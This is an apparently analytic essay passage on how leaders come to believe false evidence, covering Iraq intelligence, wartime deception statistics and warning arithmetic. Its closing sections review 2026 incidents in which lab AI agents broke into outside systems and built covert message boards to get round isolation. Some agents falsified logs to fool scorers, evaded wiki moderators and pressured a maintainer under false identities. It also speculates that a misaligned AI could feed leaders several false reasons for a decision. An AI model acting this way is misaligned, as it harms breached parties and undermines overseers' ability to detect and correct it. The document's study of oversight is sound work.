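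The President received even more confident assessments than Congress did. His daily briefs often left out uncertainty, used information from a known fabricator and had headlines more alarming than the text beneath them. Reports from one source could look like separate pieces of evidence when they arrived on different mornings. A leader who read these briefs every day had good reason to think Iraq had the weapons.

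Bush's and Powell's behaviour gives this view some support. The White House removed the uranium sentence in October when the CIA asked it to. Powell spent days checking his speech for weak claims, which suggests he cared whether they were true.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reached similar conclusions in July 2004. *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, notes that the committee's members approved the findings unanimously, although Wyden, a Democrat, also wrote separately about policy failures. According to The Independent, the committee accused Tenet in its report of giving politicians skewed advice and leaving out other agencies' dissent.

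But neither inquiry settled what the leaders would have done with better intelligence. The analysts may have made honest mistakes, but the leaders might have gone to war without them. Bush had asked the commission to explain how the agencies had got Iraq so wrong. The Independent complained that the Senate report did not address whether the administration had manipulated the evidence. The committee left the question of how policymakers used intelligence to a second phase, which Rockefeller was still presenting in instalments two years later (*Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, 2006).

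### The case that the leaders had already decided

The order in which the government asked for papers suggests it was more interested in persuading the public than in finding out what weapons Iraq had. In May 2002 the White House asked intelligence officials for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, though there was no up-to-date classified estimate to base it on. Senators, who expected to vote soon on the use of force, asked for a classified estimate in September and gave the agencies three weeks to write it.

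The public paper appeared on 4 October 2002. Global Policy Forum's *Senate Panel Cites Exaggerations in Paper Made Public in 2002* reports the Senate committee's finding that the paper presented estimates as facts and left out or weakened dissent. Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* compares a draft of the British government's paper with the final version and argues that the American and British governments worked together to build support for an invasion.

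The administration's warnings also grew stronger without new evidence. The Los Angeles Times found that Bush and his aides spoke in increasingly dire terms about germ weapons, although Curveball had told them nothing new for two years. The administration revived the uranium claim in January, after the CIA had objected to it in October. When ElBaradei exposed the forgery, the administration did not pause or ask for a new estimate.

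Some of this may have affected the intelligence too, without anyone giving an order. The Department of Energy's representative told the commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but he conceded that it had not wanted to say the opposite before the war.

This evidence shows that the government was campaigning for war well before the invasion, but it is weaker evidence that the leaders knew their claims were false. A president who was sure that an enemy had germ weapons would also want to publish a frightening paper about them. Bush could have believed in the weapons and still have been unwilling to change his mind about the war.

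### Deceived leaders and committed ones

A leader who acts because he believes a false claim should reconsider when he learns the truth. But if he has other reasons for his decision and uses the claim to support it, he can stop relying on the claim, or even admit that it was wrong, without changing the decision.

The Niger documents alone cannot show which kind of leader Bush was, because they were a small part of the case. The October estimate left uranium out of its key judgements. The CIA thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme mainly because Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the agency believed were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy correctly doubted this, since the tubes matched those in Iraqi rockets. It still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, partly because of the Niger story. When ElBaradei exposed the forgery, he weakened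 the department's argument but not the CIA's, so even a deceived president could reasonably have continued towards war.

The inspectors' other findings are a better test. On 7 March ElBaradei questioned the rest of the nuclear case too, and he was willing to examine new evidence. A leader who was going to war because of the nuclear threat could have learned a great deal by waiting a few months. Keeping an army waiting in the Gulf would have cost much less than a war. Bush's government chose not to wait, which suggests that by March the decision no longer depended on what inspectors found. However, anyone who believed Curveball would have expected inspectors to miss laboratories on trucks. CIA analysts had already taken years of fruitless searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

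The most likely explanation is that Bush and his closest advisers sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons and had committed themselves to war before the exposure. Powell may have been more open to persuasion. In February 2001 he had called the policy of containing Iraq successful, and he took more care over the evidence than anyone else. If someone had told him about Curveball on 4 February, he would probably have dropped the laboratories from his speech, as he had dropped the uranium claim. It is much less clear whether he would then have opposed the war, or whether Bush would have listened.

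Open information helps to expose lies, but a free press gives leaders little protection from false evidence that is kept secret. The IAEA needed only 27 days to expose false documents that American agencies had held for nearly four months, but it could do so only because the United States handed them over. No journalist or inspector could question Curveball, and the BND was prepared to publicly deny its own doubts about him.

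Exposing a false claim promptly and publicly helps only if the decision depends on that claim. Kennedy's photographs in 1962 answered the question he was trying to decide, whereas the forgery's exposure in 2003 removed one argument among several for a policy that already had momentum. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* also continues after a press leak, because most of its members are more worried about China. A misaligned AI could therefore look for leaders who already favour the decision it wants and give them several separate reasons for it. Journalists might then show that one or two of those reasons are false without changing the decision.

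## How often deception of leaders works, and why warnings are discounted

Mincemeat and Fortitude are famous because they worked, and Barbarossa is famous because Stalin's mistake did so much damage. These cases show how leaders come to believe something false, but they can't be used to estimate how often deception succeeds, because historians seldom write about deceptions that the other side ignored.

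### A count of 168 battles

Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, made the best-known attempt at a count. He studied 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. He tried to include every operation that opened a war, campaign or major battle and involved surprise or deception on a scale that concerned national leaders or high commands, and he found 68. He added 47 smaller battles with surprise or deception, and 53 for which he had specific evidence of neither.

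He counted a case as deception if the attacker intended to mislead, and as surprise if the victim failed to predict the attack. His data could therefore include failed deceptions, where the victim predicted the attack anyway.

| Battles | Victim surprised | Victim not surprised | Share surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, with deception | 49 | 7 | 88% |
| Smaller, with deception | 25 | 3 | 89% |
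| All sizes, without deception | 30 | 53 | 36% |

Deception was also associated with lighter losses for the attacker. Excluding the most extreme cases, victims lost an average of 6.3 men for each man the attacker lost when the attacker used deception and achieved surprise, and 2.0 when the attacker achieved surprise without deception. When deception failed to produce surprise, the figure was 1.3, about the same as in battles with neither deception nor surprise. The 1.3 figure comes from only five cases, but they suggest that an attacker loses little by trying deception.

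*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a study for the CIA from the early 1980s, drew ten rules for deceivers from historical cases, psychology and game theory. Much of its historical evidence came from Whaley's cases, so it does not confirm his figures independently.

### How selection inflates the figures

Whaley warns that none of his three groups is a random sample. He himself picked the 53 battles that involved neither surprise nor deception, and the 36% in the table depends on how many he picked. If he had picked 106, the figure would have been 22%. The gap between 88% and 36% therefore can't measure how much deception adds to an attacker's chances.

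The 88% looks firmer because he tried to find every strategic case. But in an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explains that only six cases reached him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he began searching closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a good way to uncover hidden deceptions, but it meant that he looked hardest in the battles where a deception, if there was one, had worked. Another 42 failed deceptions, fewer than three per war, would bring the success rate down to 50%.

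Surprise can also follow a deception without being caused by it. Whaley lists three other causes: secrecy, the victim's preconceptions, and a response too slow to matter. He treats surprise as either present or absent, although he later wrote that it is probably never complete and that he had never been comfortable with his measure of its degree.

His figures do support the more modest conclusion that deception often accompanied successful surprise attacks, including attacks on people who knew a good deal about deception. The British, whom he considers masters of deception, still believed that Hitler might invade England more than a year after he had cancelled the plan. The figures provide very little evidence about the chance that any particular deception will succeed.

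### Cockade, a deception that failed

In the summer of 1943 the Allies were fighting in the Mediterranean and wanted the Germans to keep strong forces in France. Lieutenant General Frederick Morgan, who led the early planning for the invasion of France, finished drafting a deception plan called Cockade on 3 June. According to Coldspur's *The Demise of PROSPER*, its aims were "pinning the enemy in the West" and keeping the Germans expecting a large cross-Channel attack that year. It had three parts, all due to culminate in September. Tindall threatened Norway, Wadham threatened an American landing in Brittany, and Starkey threatened the Pas-de-Calais.

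Starkey was the most ambitious. HistoryNet reports that the Allies timed it to coincide with their real landing at Salerno, in Italy, so that the Germans would hesitate to send troops there. The planners also hoped to draw the German air force into a battle over the Channel and inflict heavy losses on it.

On 9 September a fleet sailed towards Boulogne under heavy air cover and then turned back. The Germans hardly reacted, and the air battle did not happen. Cockade was meant to keep German divisions in France, but during 1943 the Germans moved many of their better ones to Italy, the Balkans and Russia. Hitler ordered an end to this weakening of the west only on 3 November, when the Allies could no longer have invaded before the following spring.

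The Germans had good reasons for staying calm. They correctly doubted that the Allies were ready to invade France in 1943, and they could see that the Allies were attacking Italy. The Allies had just taken Sicily, Italy's surrender became public on 8 September, and the Salerno landing began the same day Starkey reached its climax.

The planners also lacked the ships and aircraft to make the threat look real. Britain had too few landing craft, and few American troops for an attack on Brittany. The Royal Navy refused to risk battleships as bait. Arthur Harris, who commanded the British heavy bombers, thought the plan was play-acting and gave it limited help. These refusals were sensible because the ships and bombers were needed for real operations, but an invasion fleet without battleships or enough landing craft looks much like an exercise.

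Fortitude threatened the same coast nine months later and succeeded. By then the Germans were sure that an invasion was coming and wondered only where. Those who believed the Fortitude story could also explain away contrary evidence by taking the Normandy landings for a feint, whereas nothing in the Cockade story accounted for the missing landing craft. During Cockade, the Germans could also easily wait, because autumn weather would soon rule out an invasion.

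Cockade may have had some delayed benefit, since some of the non-existent Allied divisions that the Germans counted in Britain by January 1944 were probably invented for it. But as part of the operation, British bombers aiming at German guns near Boulogne wrecked the town of Le Portel and killed several hundred French civilians.

Whaley gives Cockade, a bluff that failed, no case of its own. He does include a similar bluff that he counts as a success, Germany's pretence of preparing to invade England after September 1940. Neither bluff opened a battle, so that would not justify omitting only Cockade as a case.

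### Confirming a belief

Magruder's principle, one of the ten rules in *Deception Maxims*, would have predicted Cockade's failure. It holds that it is generally easier to make someone keep a belief he already has than to give him a new one. The principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In April 1862, at Yorktown in Virginia, he made his small force look bigger by marching it about in view of a much larger Union army. The Union commander, George McClellan, was already inclined to overestimate his enemies, and he began a month-long siege.

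Fortitude fits the principle well, because the Germans already expected a landing in the Pas-de-Calais. Mincemeat fits less well. Its forged letters supported Hitler's fear of an attack on the Balkans, but they also led German analysts away from their correct judgement that the Allies would invade Sicily first. So forged evidence can change a belief, at least when some influential people would like it to change.

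The principle is hard to test because a deception that confirms a belief can appear to work without changing anything. If Hitler would have guarded the Pas-de-Calais anyway, Fortitude would look like a success even if it had no effect. When a deception like Cockade, which is meant to make people do something new, fails, the failure is visible. Some of the apparent advantage of confirming beliefs may therefore come from counting deceptions that made no difference as successes. I still expect most of the advantage to be real, because leaders scrutinize a false report less when it fits what they already think.

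A deceiver can also succeed without convincing the victim of any particular lie. Whaley recommends offering the victim at least two false possibilities besides the true one. A victim who doesn't accept the main lie still has to choose among several plausible dangers, and may spread his forces over all of them.

### Independent channels

Another of the rules is named after R. V. Jones, a British physicist who worked in scientific intelligence during the war. Under this rule, deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but a lie becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of them. Jones argued for examining a suspected fake by several different means at once. A dummy tank, for example, may look right in a photograph but not give off the heat of a real one.

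The two halves are consistent when we consider who controls each information channel. The Germans in 1944 had several channels, but the British controlled nearly all of them. Kennedy in 1962 needed only one channel that Khrushchev didn't control, as long as someone used it to look in the right place.

The number of channels is therefore a poor measure of a leader's safety. Whaley measured the sophistication of a deception by counting the types of channel the deceiver used, and later called this measure "crude (but surprisingly effective)". The count can indicate the deceiver's effort, but not whether the victim had one good source left.

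### Preconceptions and missing evidence

Whaley found more or less specific warnings in every case of surprise he examined, and he attributed at most four of 61 strategic surprises mainly to the attacker's secrecy. This suggests that victims were usually surprised because they misjudged the warnings they had.

In his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why leaders discount warnings. People fit new information into the theories they already hold. This can be rational, since nobody could learn much from ambiguous reports without some theory of what they mean, and scientists do the same. But it lets leaders explain away each report that conflicts with their theory separately. Jervis suggested that contrary evidence is therefore more likely to change someone's mind if it arrives all at once than in small pieces.

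The claim that preconceptions matter more than missing evidence is probably right for Stalin, who had plenty of evidence. It is less convincing for Cuba, where analysts expected no missiles but changed their minds as soon as they had a photograph. Whaley's finding about warnings also has a weakness, because historians search the files after a disaster for reports that predicted it, and a large intelligence service will usually have some. To know whether a leader should have listened, we would also have to count the similar reports that turned out to be wrong.

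In Whaley's partial count, false alarms preceded 20 battles, and the attack surprised the victim in 17 of them (85%), compared with 59% of the other 143. The first group is small and the comparison includes the battles he picked himself, so the difference may be exaggerated. But one plausible reason for it is that attackers often postpone, which makes an accurate spy look wrong. About 44% of the operations he studied started late, and in at least five of the 17 cases, some of the "false" alarms had been correct when the spy sent them. Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer opposed to Hitler, gave the Dutch several dates for the attack on their country that were correct until Hitler changed them. By the time Oster sent the right one, in May 1940, he had a poor record.

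### What a warning is worth

A single warning may prove little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks there is a 2% chance that someone is deceiving him about something important, and that he would get a warning in 80% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such situations, 20 would be real deceptions and 980 would be harmless. He would get warnings in 16 of the real cases and 98 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a warning is true is about 14% (16 out of 114).

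A second warning of the same quality, from an independent source, would occur in about 13 of those 16 real cases and 10 of the 98 harmless ones. That raises the probability to 57%. If the second warning repeats the first source, it occurs whenever the first one does, and the probability stays at 14%.

So a reasonable leader can ignore a true warning. Whether he should depends on how much harm or disruption acting would cause. If the chance of harm is 14%, a precaution that would fully prevent it is worth taking when the harm is more than about seven times as bad as the precaution. A leader facing a possible catastrophe should usually act on the first warning if doing so causes little disruption, for instance by pausing a project for a week. Ignoring the warning is easier to defend when the precaution is itself dangerous, as Stalin believed mobilisation was.

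The same arithmetic shows how much preconceptions matter. If the leader starts at 0.1% instead of 2%, two independent warnings raise his estimate only to 6%. He has handled the evidence correctly, but his starting belief may have been a bad one. A leader who explains away reports one at a time, as Jervis describes, makes a different mistake. He decides that each warning is probably false and goes back to 2%, so the next one raises his estimate only to 14%, however many came before it.

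Leaders can also misjudge whether warnings are independent. Someone who mistakes one source for two will put the probability at 57% when it should be 14%, which is how a planted accusation gains weight. Someone who thinks all his critics are working together will stay at 14% however many of them speak up. Stalin gave several accurate warnings too little weight because he saw British influence behind them.

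Evidence of deception helps most when it rarely appears in harmless cases. Suppose the leader gets a photograph or recording of a kind that would turn up in 80% of real deceptions but only 0.5% of harmless situations. It raises the probability of deception from 2% to 77%, more than two ordinary warnings do. Making the warnings more sensitive helps far less. If a warning occurred in every case of deception but still occurred in 10% of harmless cases, it would raise the probability only to 17%.

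A deceiver can exploit this by setting off false alarms on purpose. If warnings sounded in 40% of harmless cases, one warning would raise the probability only to 4%. Egypt did something similar before it attacked Israel in October 1973, holding repeated exercises near the Suez Canal so that preparations for war looked routine. Israel had also raised its readiness that May, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. The researchers in *AI 2027* also faced false alarms from their error-prone tools, though nobody had set them off deliberately.

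### Why Betts thinks such failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. In the best-known cases, he wrote, the leaders who read the analysts' work made the crucial mistakes most often, the analysts sometimes did, and the people who collected the information seldom did. Leaders are busy, have views of their own and must make decisions from ambiguous evidence, and reorganising an intelligence agency cannot change that.

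He also thought that each proposed remedy creates a new problem. Leaders could assume the worst, but they would spend a great deal on false alarms and might provoke the enemy they feared. In the illustration above, a leader who acted on every warning would act 114 times, 98 of them on false alarms, and would probably soon stop. Leaders could hear from several competing agencies, but then they could choose the answer they liked. They could appoint a devil's advocate, but people learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. Reforms also decay, because a warning office that has seen no attack for ten years looks like a waste of money.

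Michael Handel, a historian of intelligence, pointed out in a 1977 article on the October war that a correct warning can look false because leaders acted on it. The threatened country mobilises, the enemy sees this and calls off the attack, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the enemy would have attacked. Leaders may then trust the source less, even though its warning prevented an attack. Collections of battles also probably omit these cases, because no battle took place. This makes warnings look less useful than they are, and deception more successful, because any deception the enemy tried in these cases failed.

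Betts argues persuasively that no remedy will prevent every failure, but he doesn't show, or claim to show, that leaders can't reduce the number of failures. Most of the remedies he criticises make leaders quicker or slower to react to the evidence they have, so fewer missed attacks mean more false alarms, and vice versa. A new source of evidence that the deceiver can't influence, such as a camera over San Cristóbal, can reduce both.

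Whaley is more optimistic about analysis itself. He objects to Roberta Wohlstetter's theory, based on the attack on Pearl Harbor, that true signals get lost among irrelevant reports and become visible only in hindsight. If an enemy has deliberately produced some of the confusion, an analyst can study it for clues to what the enemy wants him to believe. Whaley noticed that analysts who spotted a dummy tank crossed it off the map. He suggested plotting the dummies on a separate map, because an enemy who builds a false army in one place probably means to attack in another. The method works only if someone has recognised at least one fake, and Whaley found no intelligence service that had tried it.

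## How soon laboratory leaders learned what their AI agents had done in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the break-ins happened while the companies were testing the agents. These incidents provide real dates for measuring how long it takes for an agent's actions to be exposed.

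As far as anyone has reported, no agent in these incidents was trying to mislead a laboratory's leaders. The incidents therefore show how quickly leaders learned what agents had done, but they can't show whether leaders would believe the evidence if a capable AI were arguing against it.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Detection | Leaders or affected party told | Public told | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
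| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | OpenAI's top leaders: unknown | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then the laboratory |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | By 12 August | Agency on 10 September; Prime Minister's office about 19 September | 23 September | The laboratory |
| OpenAI: German wiki | By June | By the wiki's moderators, by June; by OpenAI, unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | Outside researchers |
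| Anthropic: test breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | The laboratory |
| Google: test breach | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | A journalist |

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

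Hugging Face used AI to investigate more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. This supports the view that people are hard to deceive in a world with many AI systems, since the victim could study the attack without help from the company whose agents had carried it out. But this depended on a suitable model being available outside the large American laboratories.

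OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, but the company did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

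On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face and said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The alert on 19 July was internal, but the attack had ended six days earlier. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted.

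OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its agents were behind it. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold on a Hugging Face machine to administrator control over several groups of servers. If the decision window is the time in which OpenAI could have prevented that, it closed more than a week before the company knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's own staff and AI systems stopped the intrusion.

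Even on 19 July, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, at 17:37 UTC rather than 12:03. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Those credentials would have been useful to an AI that wanted to keep its operators ignorant, but OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to their attempts to solve the test problems.

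Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted fairly quickly. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had evidence of the problem long before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, which let agents communicate when OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated found the message board again. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

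On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It rebuilt the service, tightened its controls and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen the communication in May.

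The late May observations came about six weeks before the attack and eight weeks before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. For most of that time, somebody already had the evidence, but it didn't reach the people who could act on it, and those who looked into the June alert did not think it serious enough to stop a test. If leaders had known about both the May and June observations, they might well have kept the tests closed after 5 July.

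Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An agent leaving a note for another agent to find a missing file could easily have seemed like a curiosity, and a large laboratory must see many odd results that lead to nothing. Still, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

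OpenAI plausibly attributes the confusion to agent behaviour that does not always fit the usual categories of a safety problem or a security problem. A safety researcher may see a model cheating on a test while a security engineer sees suspicious network traffic, and each has only part of the evidence. The company says it is writing rules on which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must be told and who may stop the work. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond soon.

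OpenAI says its new monitoring, which uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, early enough to help. But it also says it used hindsight from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor that catches a known attack in old records may still miss an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it decides to stop the test, and the person who received one on 27 June did not.

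### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked one of its internal agents to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

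| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The Prime Minister's office hears | 10 to about 19 September | 9 days |
| The Prime Minister tells the public | About 19 to 23 September | 4 days |

The first stage lasted at most 54 days, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it somewhat earlier. The team was searching through billions of past agent runs, a search it had begun after the revelations about Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Australian government had not noticed the breach. The discovery of what happened to Hugging Face, a victim in another country, therefore helped to expose the Australian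 breach, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer.

OpenAI then waited about a month before telling anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI had some reason to check before telling a foreign government that one of the government's machines had been hacked. But the agency was better placed to check its own portal, and OpenAI could have sent it a provisional warning. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, when he said it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

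OpenAI also emailed its warning to the wrong place, an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for the public to report security flaws. The message arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and the agency's security staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI safety institute learned of it only around four days later.

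Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He had good reason to complain, since the company accounts for 83 of the 96 days between the breach and his announcement. But nine of the remaining 13 days passed after his own government had received an accurate written warning. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

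Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* presents the new measures as an attempt to regain Australians' confidence. Kwon also supported laws that would make companies report such breaches. A legal deadline could considerably shorten the second stage in the table but not the first, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found.

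### Incidents with incomplete dates

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were breached. The earliest breach happened at least three months before the disclosure, but we don't know when Anthropic detected each one, so we can't tell how long it was unaware of them. Axios reports that Meta also admitted, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems in testing.

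Google did not confirm a test breach from May until September, after a journalist had reported it. This is the only case in the table that the press exposed. It is unclear whether Google's leaders learned of the breach from the report or had known for months.

In the German case, OpenAI agents used a public wiki to exchange messages. Fortune (2026) describes a report by outside researchers, who found that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. One agent then posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI's employees had found out and shut the agents down. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish who at OpenAI knew or when they found out.

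These agents tried to avoid interference from the human moderators of a wiki, which makes the episode more worrying than a simple break-in. But the moderators saw the pages and deleted them without needing to know what the agents were or who had built them.

There were probably more incidents that nobody had announced. When a reporter asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether his company's agents might have hacked other systems, he replied, "I mean there could be, yeah", according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. The Medicare breach had already happened, though OpenAI may not yet have found it. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour by its agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had documented 44 incidents at major developers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*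 reports. In these incidents, agents faked results, acted against their users' intentions or escaped from tests.

The delays in the table probably underestimate the delay across all such incidents, because a delay can be measured only after somebody exposes the incident. Several disclosures also came soon after Hugging Face's, when companies had a new reason to search their records. Without that attack, some of the other incidents might have taken much longer to come out. But laboratories that now search regularly should find future incidents sooner.

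### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the Hugging Face attack. In six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

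The investigators also looked for signs that the agents had tried to hide their actions. At least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the records contained some falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reasoning was always about fooling the test's automated scorer, never humans. The falsified entries they found were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

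This is the strongest evidence that the agents were not trying to deceive OpenAI's leaders. It is also concerning, because staff and outside investigators rely on the same records. Whatever its intention, an agent that alters them to get a better score damages the evidence people would use to discover its behaviour.

The investigation was less independent than its title suggests, as Wijk and colleagues largely acknowledge. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they describe. The agreed questions did not cover how OpenAI detected the attack, how well its safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Fortune (2026) also points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7–13 July. That excluded the warnings of May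 and June, so OpenAI is the only source on the events that matter most for measuring exposure delay.

The investigators would have learned much less from a single short inspection. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They returned to study a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and revised their report significantly.

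They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack, though it ran only about 5% of the attacking agents. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. Because some of the attackers had run on the same model, the review was not fully independent. Using another company's model would have reduced this problem, but it might have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

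### A maintainer who refused and a model that OpenAI shelved

Two other episodes are more relevant to the argument about misleading a few people. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that agents in a July test had used false identities to pressure a single open-source maintainer to accept their code. A maintainer decides which changes go into a piece of freely available software, and this one refused the agents' code.

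In this case the agents did target one person whose consent they needed. Several invented people asking for the same thing can look like independent support, as Garbo's imaginary sub-agents did in 1944. But the maintainer could inspect the code, whoever had sent it, and could refuse it without losing much. We can learn very little from one refusal about how often such pressure would work, especially on someone who is tired, busy or looking for help with a project.

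In the second episode, the evidence reached leaders in time. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's leaders evidently believed this evidence and gave up a valuable product launch because of it.

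This counts against the idea that competition will always make leaders ignore bad news, as the committee does in the first ending of *AI 2027*. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But it also had unusually strong reasons to be careful, because it had spent the summer apologising for its agents. Leaders might respond differently to the same test results in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

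The model's failure was also visible. If a misaligned AI behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, its developers would have no evidence against it to act on. The shelving shows that leaders can respond when a test detects a problem, but not that their tests detect most problems.

Cancelling a public release may not end the danger. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model internally without offering it to customers, so the important decision may be whether to allow that internal use, months before any launch date.

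### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a faster way to expose what AI agents do. Laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them, instead of giving the evaluators a finished model to test or inviting them in after an accident. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor but has no legal force.

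An embedded evaluator could shorten several parts of the exposure delay. If one had seen the message board in late May and had the right to report directly to OpenAI's board or to a government, they could have done so without waiting for one internal team to tell another. An evaluator whose salary and career did not depend on finishing the tests might also have judged the alert of 27 June more strictly. Governments could have heard about the Medicare breach in August.

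Merely adding another observer would achieve much less. OpenAI's own employees saw the warning signs, so finding them was not the main difficulty. The evaluator would need authority to stop a test, or at least to make someone senior explain in writing why it should continue. Laboratories understandably object that evaluators would learn commercial secrets and that each false alarm could delay expensive research. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for access may also become reluctant to challenge the company.

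METR proposes that companies track misbehaviour systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. It says those researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In August, Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack, or analyse its training data. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

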